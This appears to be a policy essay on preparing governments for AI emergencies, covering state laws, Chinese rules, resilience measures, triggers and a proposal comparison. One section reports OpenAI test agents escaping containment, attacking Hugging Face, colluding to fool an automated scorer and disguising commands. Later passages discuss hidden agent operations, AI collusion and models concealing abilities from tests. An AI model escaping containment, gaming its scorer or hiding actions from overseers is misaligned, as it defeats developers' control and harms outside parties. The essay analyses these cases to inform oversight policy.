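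Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every step. President Biden's executive order required developers to report safety test results, but not a dangerous ability that employees noticed outside a formal test. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why it mattered. The government's National Preparedness Report didn't cover AI. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with company employees, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside companies, written plans with clear triggers, and drills. Their scenarios are invented, so they can reveal a missing procedure but not how well officials would perform in a real crisis.

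President Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025 when he revoked Biden's order. But his administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for adding AI to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents. Six companies agreed under the White House Accord to hire auditors similar to the proposed inspectors, though these auditors will not work for the government.

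States have filled part of the gap in detection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws mainly require disclosure, so a state that receives an alarming report still needs a plan for responding.

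China already has a general emergency system into which it can fit AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and define four severity levels. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) considers the preparations underdeveloped. Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and only three of thirteen Chinese developers in one survey had published risk evaluation results.

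Chinese regulators can act quickly, however. When companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. Restricting OpenClaw was much easier than containing an AI system that resists control would be. Still, the episode suggests that China's weakness is in finding catastrophic risks early, while the United States also lacks a settled procedure for acting on them.

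### Laws that take effect after the models have changed

Even a government that accepts a warning needs time to act on it. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. For scale, the model that set the record in November 2026 beat the previous best by 5 points. The table shows how much the best score would rise at that rate between the date each state law was signed and the date its duties begin.

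| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Expected rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 4 points |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 14 points |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 20 points |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the index keeps rising at the same rate, the best score will be at least 15 points higher by the time those audits start than it is today.

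The index measures general ability rather than danger, and a higher score doesn't by itself make a law obsolete. The California and New York laws adapt to some extent, because each company must state in its plan what precautions it will take when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A new model can trigger stricter precautions without a new law. But companies write these plans themselves, which is a weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a voluntary commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

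### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two models could hack, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in a closed test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

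Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal data and credentials, but no tampering with its public models. Safety filters meant to prevent misuse hindered the company's response to the attack. When staff tried to analyze it with leading commercial AI models, the filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, and staff had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

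OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using shared software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrative control of that software. OpenAI took the software offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing two days later.

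The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This was under-triage on a small scale, because staff saw the signs and handled them as routine faults.

Researchers from two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning indicates that most did so to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a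 way to produce the test answers, which OpenAI had said in July were their goal. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was also so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and the agents often made mistakes.

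### A warning or an ordinary security failure?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning and perhaps the last clear one. In earlier cases, single agents had cheated by editing a test or finding an answer file. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with those cases, this one feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra worries that future agents could secretly keep running inside an AI company and recruit newer models while the company handed them more and more of its work. Cotra expects frontier agents to be able to set up such a hidden operation by about the end of February 2027.

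Others blame OpenAI's security. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in July that the company had disabled its own safeguards, built a poor test environment, and then described its failure in a way that advertised the power of its models. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, adds that the test was supposed to make the systems hack, so their hacking was no surprise.

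These objections explain how the agents got out better than they explain what the agents did next. OpenAI asked its agents to solve hacking problems inside a closed environment, but hundreds of them cooperated to attack an outside company and mislead the scorer. Klonick wrote before the August reports revealed most of this. It is also not reassuring that one of the richest AI companies made ordinary mistakes, because a dangerous system could escape the same way. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

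*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay Archer (2026) wrote with Nobel Suhendra, is a later objection that takes the August findings into account. It argues that an agent that pursues a test score to absurd lengths lacks a central part of general intelligence, the ability to ask whether its task still makes sense. On this view, the incident exposed a limit of the technology. But an agent can do serious damage without good judgment, and the essay accepts that such systems are still risky.

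The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their agents for days without noticing, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many untested steps separate that from a hidden group of agents controlling a company, let alone a government. Cotra's 50% describes an impression of how far the agents' behavior has moved, not a probability.

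### Would a late response be harsher?

Some supporters of early action argue that it would also protect freedom. If a disaster strikes before a government has prepared, frightened legislators will quickly pass broad powers, because nobody has worked out which narrow ones would be enough. Fewer options may also remain by then, for example if someone has already stolen or published a model's weights. In their scenario of AI that escapes control, Wasil and colleagues expect the United States would probably nationalize AI development.

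The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 supports part of this argument. Earlier that year a national commission had warned of attacks on American soil and proposed an agency for homeland security, but Congress did not create one until 2002. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks. The government later used a section of the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board said it had found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which this program made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

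But the PATRIOT Act was only partly improvised. Officials had wanted some of its powers for years, and after the attacks they had enough votes to pass them. Britain fits the argument even less well, because it was legally well prepared. A comprehensive Terrorism Act had come into force there in February 2001, yet Parliament passed another law that December, which allowed the government to imprison foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Britain's highest court ruled against this power in 2004, and Parliament replaced it the next year.

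Having a law ready therefore doesn't guarantee restraint after a disaster. Preventing the disaster is more reliable. Strong, locked cockpit doors might have stopped the hijackings and would have cost very little compared with what followed. Similarly, better containment of test agents would do more to avoid harsh AI laws than an emergency law that takes effect only after a catastrophe, and it would give officials no new powers to misuse.

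Governments also improvise when there has been no disaster. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Klonick. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that these controls had become a makeshift off switch for frontier AI and raised serious due process problems. This supports the case for writing clear powers in advance. But if Congress adds a new power and leaves the old one in place, officials will be able to use either.

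Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to report incidents and be able to shut down or slow their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that an off switch would not have fixed the poor safeguards behind the incident, and that bad rules are hard to remove once companies have adapted to them. An off switch would also have been of little use to OpenAI during the attack, when it did not know its agents were responsible. The reporting requirement might have helped more if it had covered the warning signs in May and June.

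California's law already covers some of this activity, since it requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face was far smaller. A high threshold means companies don't have to report trivial faults, but it can also keep officials from learning about the small failures that would give them time to prepare.

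### How to tell whether a window is closing

Skeptics can reply that people who want emergency action always claim that time is running out. Even Amodei, who now wants a slowdown, thinks the immediate pause others demanded in 2023 would have made little sense. If people call every new model the last chance to act, experience can never refute the claim. Opponents of regulation can make a claim that is just as hard to refute by saying, as the asbestos companies did, that the evidence concerns old conditions and that more research is needed.

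Better evidence would show how quickly people are losing the ability to notice a problem or correct it. One useful measure is the time between an incident and its discovery. In July, nine days passed between the start of the most serious phase of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved. People's ability to respond in time is shrinking if later tests show agents doing damage faster while companies take just as long to notice, and growing if companies learn to catch such behavior within minutes.

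Investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents had written out their reasoning in a form people could read. It would be a warning sign if a growing share of transcripts contained disguised commands, or if the written reasoning no longer matched what the agents did, because outsiders would find the next incident harder to understand. Dependence on a model would be another warning sign. A company can easily switch off a test agent, but shutting down a model that runs hospitals and power grids could itself cause deaths, so regulators could ask how long essential services would keep working without it.

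Forecasts with dates also make the claim easier to check. By March 2027, independent evaluators could test under controlled conditions whether frontier agents can set up and hide the kind of operation Cotra describes. If the agents fail repeatedly even with researchers' help, that would count against her forecast, and a new six-month deadline would deserve less trust. If they succeed, governments would have evidence of the danger before it caused a disaster, although the test would not show that agents would attempt this on their own.

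## Which measures are worth taking whether or not the alarm is right?

A government unsure whether the alarm is right can start with no-regret measures, which are worth taking whether or not the danger is real. For example, a power company that learns to restore electricity faster is better prepared for both storms and AI-driven cyberattacks. People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI agree on many such measures, but not on those that protect against one danger by making another worse.

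### Four groups of resilience measures

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They build on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Officials can analyze its risks in advance, restrict it as a precaution, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or make society resilient enough to absorb harm and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it.

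They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
- Building knowledge and skill, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
- Defending against particular risks, with early-warning systems, reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and help for defenders who adopt AI.
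- Spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open models, access to AI for defense, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call everything except the last group "no regret" policies. The label fits early-warning systems better than labor market protections, since voters disagree about what a fair labor market is. Whether a policy deserves the label also depends on its price. A hotline for AI company employees is cheap enough to be worthwhile at almost any level of risk, but rebuilding every hospital's computer system might not be.

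Governments have been slow to adopt even the measures that both camps support. Kapoor and Narayanan explained why in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience needs legislators to fund it and many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which the US government does poorly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restriction can therefore look more attractive than resilience even where it would work less well.

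### Why compromise fails on open models

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread widely because they worry most about misuse and concentrated power. They accept that open models could make an uncontrollable superintelligence more likely, but doubt that a compromise between spreading and restricting AI would work.

Suppose a government licensed ten developers as a compromise between allowing only one and allowing any number. The market might still be concentrated enough to create the dependence on a few models that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. People who fear superintelligence would still have to worry that one of the ten companies might build it. The compromise could have some of the drawbacks of both policies without giving either side the protection it wants.

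Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously spread AI for now and get better at changing course. Changing course is practical for some of these measures, since a government can stop subsidizing a competitor or merge two regulators. But it cannot take back published weights, so a change of course there would affect only later models.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks the conflict is less severe. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that the leading companies' models will become dangerous long before open ones do. Governments could then slow those companies and leave open models alone, which would help open developers compete. But this would work only until open models became as dangerous. If they are a few months behind the best models, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, that would happen soon, and governments would have to choose after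 all.

### A position between the two camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) and set out the view behind it. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They value existing institutions as a source of stability and want serious reforms to them. They also want a broad set of defenses that includes aligning AI with human intentions but centers on resilience, now the most neglected part.

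Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how this position differs both from the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and from the wish to keep institutions as they are. They ask how to make clinical trials faster, whereas some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly and others reply that trials take years.

Faster drug trials are one measure worth taking whether or not the alarm is right. If officials could safely cut an eight-year trial process to six years, patients would get a new drug two years sooner. That would more than offset the delay from a one-year pause in frontier AI, and it would be just as useful without a pause.

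Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan to test for it regularly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. People on both sides of the debate could use such tests as a warning system, although each result is only weak evidence about the next generation of models.

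### If superintelligence comes fast

The case for resilience is strong if AI causes frequent accidents but no extinction. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, argues that many possible futures lie between extreme abundance and human extinction. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A country that recovers well from AI accidents could gain more from AI in the long run than the country that developed it first.

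Ordinary security might not work against a fast-moving, hostile superintelligence. AI Futures Project argues that such security depends on three conditions: defenders know they can trust some of their tools, attackers have limited resources, and no attacker can overthrow the legal system that protects the victim. A hostile superintelligence might break all three. The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but is useless against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency.

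Using AI for defense might not help either. If the attacker's and the defender's systems both have goals that their makers did not intend, the two systems could collude. Defenses might also come too late. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years, and governments could easily take that long to secure hospitals and power grids.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors, they agree that their view would fail if "strong AGI" was developed and deployed within a decade. The term means AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They do not expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. Their three co-authors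 gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both groups in that essay also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. That forecast now looks too cautious, since AI models found new attacks on cryptography in 2026. Such rapid progress makes the objection harder to dismiss, though finding an attack is far from running an open-ended research program.

Some resilience measures are useful even if superintelligence comes fast. The Asterisk essay records agreement that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, governments should build up their own expertise, and current AI should not control critical systems by itself. Audits and whistleblowers could reveal a dangerous project while people can still stop it. Backup generators in hospitals would help in a blackout but would not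 reveal such a project.

The objection is right that resilience is not enough if superintelligence is near and hard to control. Someone who believes it is will also want restrictions. The remaining problem is how to write those restrictions so that they do limited damage if the alarm is wrong.

### Restrictions that wait for a trigger

A commitment with a trigger takes effect only when testing shows that a model has a particular dangerous ability. A company might promise, for example, to cut off a model's internet access if the model can copy itself to another computer without help. If no model ever develops that ability, the restriction never applies and the main cost is testing.

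A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 comes close to this approach. It would require AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan with risk thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Federally licensed auditors would check whether developers followed the plan and whether it was good enough. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI.

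We can illustrate the value of a trigger with the invented numbers behind the threshold for action. At a 10% probability of danger, taking emergency measures immediately had an expected gain of 0.1 over preparation. Suppose a test detects a real danger 80% of the time, raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and leaves enough time for the measures to work. Waiting for the test and acting only if it signals danger gives an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.8 × 9.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.65. With the same false alarm rate, even a test that detected only a fifth of real dangers would do about as well as acting immediately.

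People who think the danger is very likely have less reason to favor a trigger. With the same figures, acting immediately becomes the better choice once the probability of danger passes about 31%, because the harm from dangers the test misses then outweighs the savings from avoiding unnecessary measures.

A trigger can fail if a model hides an ability during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have already shown that models can disguise what they do. A trigger can also fail if the company that set it abandons it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

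The trigger may also be a poor measure of danger. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover any system whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could stay below that threshold while many harmless ones exceed it. The secretary of energy could propose a better definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

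### Expiry dates and votes to renew

An expiry date ends a measure unless someone acts to keep it. The testing program in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bipartisan draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, so that states could regulate again if the federal rules proved too weak.

Expiry dates fail mainly through routine renewal. When Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. But the section under which officials collected phone records kept its expiry date, and in 2015 that deadline led Congress to hold the vote that ended bulk collection.

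Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which is how the 1979 emergency over Iran lasted so long. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that, as Trump did in 2019 during the dispute over a border wall. Requiring Congress to vote to continue an emergency would put the burden of winning a vote on those who want to keep it.

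Such a rule could also end a useful measure by accident. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. If a restriction on dangerous AI lapsed in the same way, a company could release a model during the gap, and renewal would come too late to stop it. The length of the period is also hard to choose for AI, because many generations of models could appear in seven years, while a one-year limit might encourage companies to wait until it ended.

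### Independent review, compensation and published endings

Independent reviewers could decide whether a restriction is still justified, but they need access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing, so outsiders could not easily check an alarming result. Under the bipartisan draft, the government could revoke an auditor's license for a serious loss of independence. But developers would hire the auditors, and auditors would not be liable for losses a model caused after an audit. That protection may attract more auditors, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

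Compensation would shift the cost of a false alarm from the people harmed by a restriction to the government that ordered it. Governments already pay farmers for animals that officials kill to stop a disease, partly so that farmers will report sick animals. Similarly, an AI company might report a dangerous model sooner if it knew it would not bear the whole loss.

Compensating people fairly for an AI restriction would be difficult because their losses would be hard to measure. A company could claim billions in lost profits from a model that might have failed anyway, while a patient who missed a treatment could not prove what a better model would have discovered, so most of the money might go to developers. Compensation could also reward a company for building something so dangerous that the government had to stop it, and officials might refuse to admit a false alarm if doing so triggered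 large payments.

Publishing the criteria for ending an emergency in advance can prevent officials from changing them later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI that would end once a new federal regulator was working and had set clear rules for reviewing models. But this criterion depends on the regulator's progress, so a staff shortage could prolong the pause for years after research had shown that the danger was imaginary. The pause could also end while the danger was still serious.

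The worldwide halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks. This criterion addresses the danger directly, but it may be impossible to meet if people demand proof of zero risk. A list of tests that a developer must pass would be easier to apply, but it would still fail if the tests missed the ability that mattered most or if officials kept adding more tests.

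### Emergency powers outside national security

The legal scholars Chachko and Linos argue in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that emergency powers can be legitimate in economic, health and energy crises, as well as in war and terrorism, if the safeguards are strict enough. Under the traditional legal framework, emergency measures should restore the situation before the crisis and be proportionate to that goal. Governments have increasingly used emergencies to make larger changes, and Chachko and Linos want courts to judge those changes by a different test.

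The measure would need broad support across parties and institutions, and it could not place a disproportionate burden on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Time limits and ordinary constitutional protections would still apply. Chachko and Linos reject President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's border wall as examples. They accept President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the auto industry, which the outgoing and incoming presidents and the leaders of both parties supported.

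Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, called the requirement for consensus "arbitrary and amorphous" and warned that it would permit "autocratic dictates". Chachko and Linos reply that their test is for courts in stable democracies and would add to existing limits. But the critics have a reasonable point, because the auto rescue passes the test even though Congress never explicitly authorized it.

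Consensus is also weak protection against a false alarm, since an entire political class can be wrong. Chachko and Linos acknowledge that fear can produce agreement, and rely on time limits and the protection of vulnerable groups as safeguards. Those safeguards would be hard to apply to an AI pause. Sick people would lose most from the delay if the danger were imaginary, but a real catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. Replacing the proportionality requirement removes another useful check, because that requirement makes a government explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

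### Six measures compared

The table rates six current proposals by the harm they would do if the alarm is wrong, the protection they would give if the danger is real, and how easily a government could reverse them. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Measure | Cost if the danger is unreal | Value if the danger is real | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
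| Outside audits (bipartisan draft, 2026) | Low. Fees and staff time, though audits may find ordinary faults | Moderate. Auditors may find weak safeguards but cannot block a release themselves | Easily |
| Incident reporting (same draft) | Low. Paperwork and some false alarms | Moderate. Officials get a warning, but only after something goes wrong | Easily |
| DNA synthesis screening (Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal) | Low. Some slower and costlier orders | High for AI-assisted biological attacks, low for other dangers | Easily |
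| Licensing (Senate draft, September 2026) | Moderate to high. Later products and an advantage for large firms | High if officials can recognize a dangerous model | With difficulty, once companies and officials depend on it |
| Limits on open models (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Moderate to high for researchers and small firms | Moderate. Foreign developers can still publish models | Fairly easily in law, but lost research is hard to recover |
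| Development ban (Sanders–Casar bill) | High, mainly because of the pause and the rules that follow | Potentially the highest, but low if other countries continue | With difficulty. The ban on superintelligence is permanent |

The cheap measures cost little compared with other spending on AI safety. The bipartisan draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal center that evaluates models and licenses auditors. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about ten times that annual amount to AI safety in 2026. But none of the cheap measures would stop a determined company from building superintelligence.

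The licensing proposal would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the federal regulator proved weak, states would have less power to make up for it. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require federal approval for advanced systems after its pause (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), so companies would not return to the current rules when the pause ended.

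Some people who fear superintelligence want a slowdown that is easier to reverse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, verify that neither is cheating, and keep the arrangement reversible. Such an agreement would avoid a permanent ban, but it depends on cooperation that does not yet exist.

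### Why DNA screening rates well

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. An attacker who used AI to plan a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put defenses at those later steps. Screening would be useful even if AI never helped anyone build a weapon, because people can find dangerous information without AI.

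Screening of DNA orders is also known to be weak. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Better screening would make this harder, though it would cause some delays for legitimate laboratories. It would not stop an attacker who had a machine for making DNA, and it would not help against an AI system that escaped through the internet. The rating is high because the drawbacks are small and the benefit does not depend on the extinction argument.

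### Why limits on open models are harder to judge

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would treat publishing an open model as deployment, so the developer would first have to join the federal testing program and give officials any information they needed. The bill would not ban open models, and it includes no power to refuse a release because a model did badly in the tests. That makes it milder than the Senate's licensing draft, but it defines developers very broadly, including anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system.

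A university laboratory that adapted a large open model could therefore have to join the program or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A large company could hire lawyers to handle this, but the laboratory might give up the research. If the danger was unreal, society would lose some of the independent research that could have shown that.

If the danger is real, the testing program could let officials examine a model before anyone copies it, though not a model that a foreign company has already published. There is a case for a short delay in releasing open models with new and dangerous abilities, because Congress could repeal a mistaken limit but nobody could recall a dangerous model. That case is much weaker for restricting models whose abilities are already widely available.
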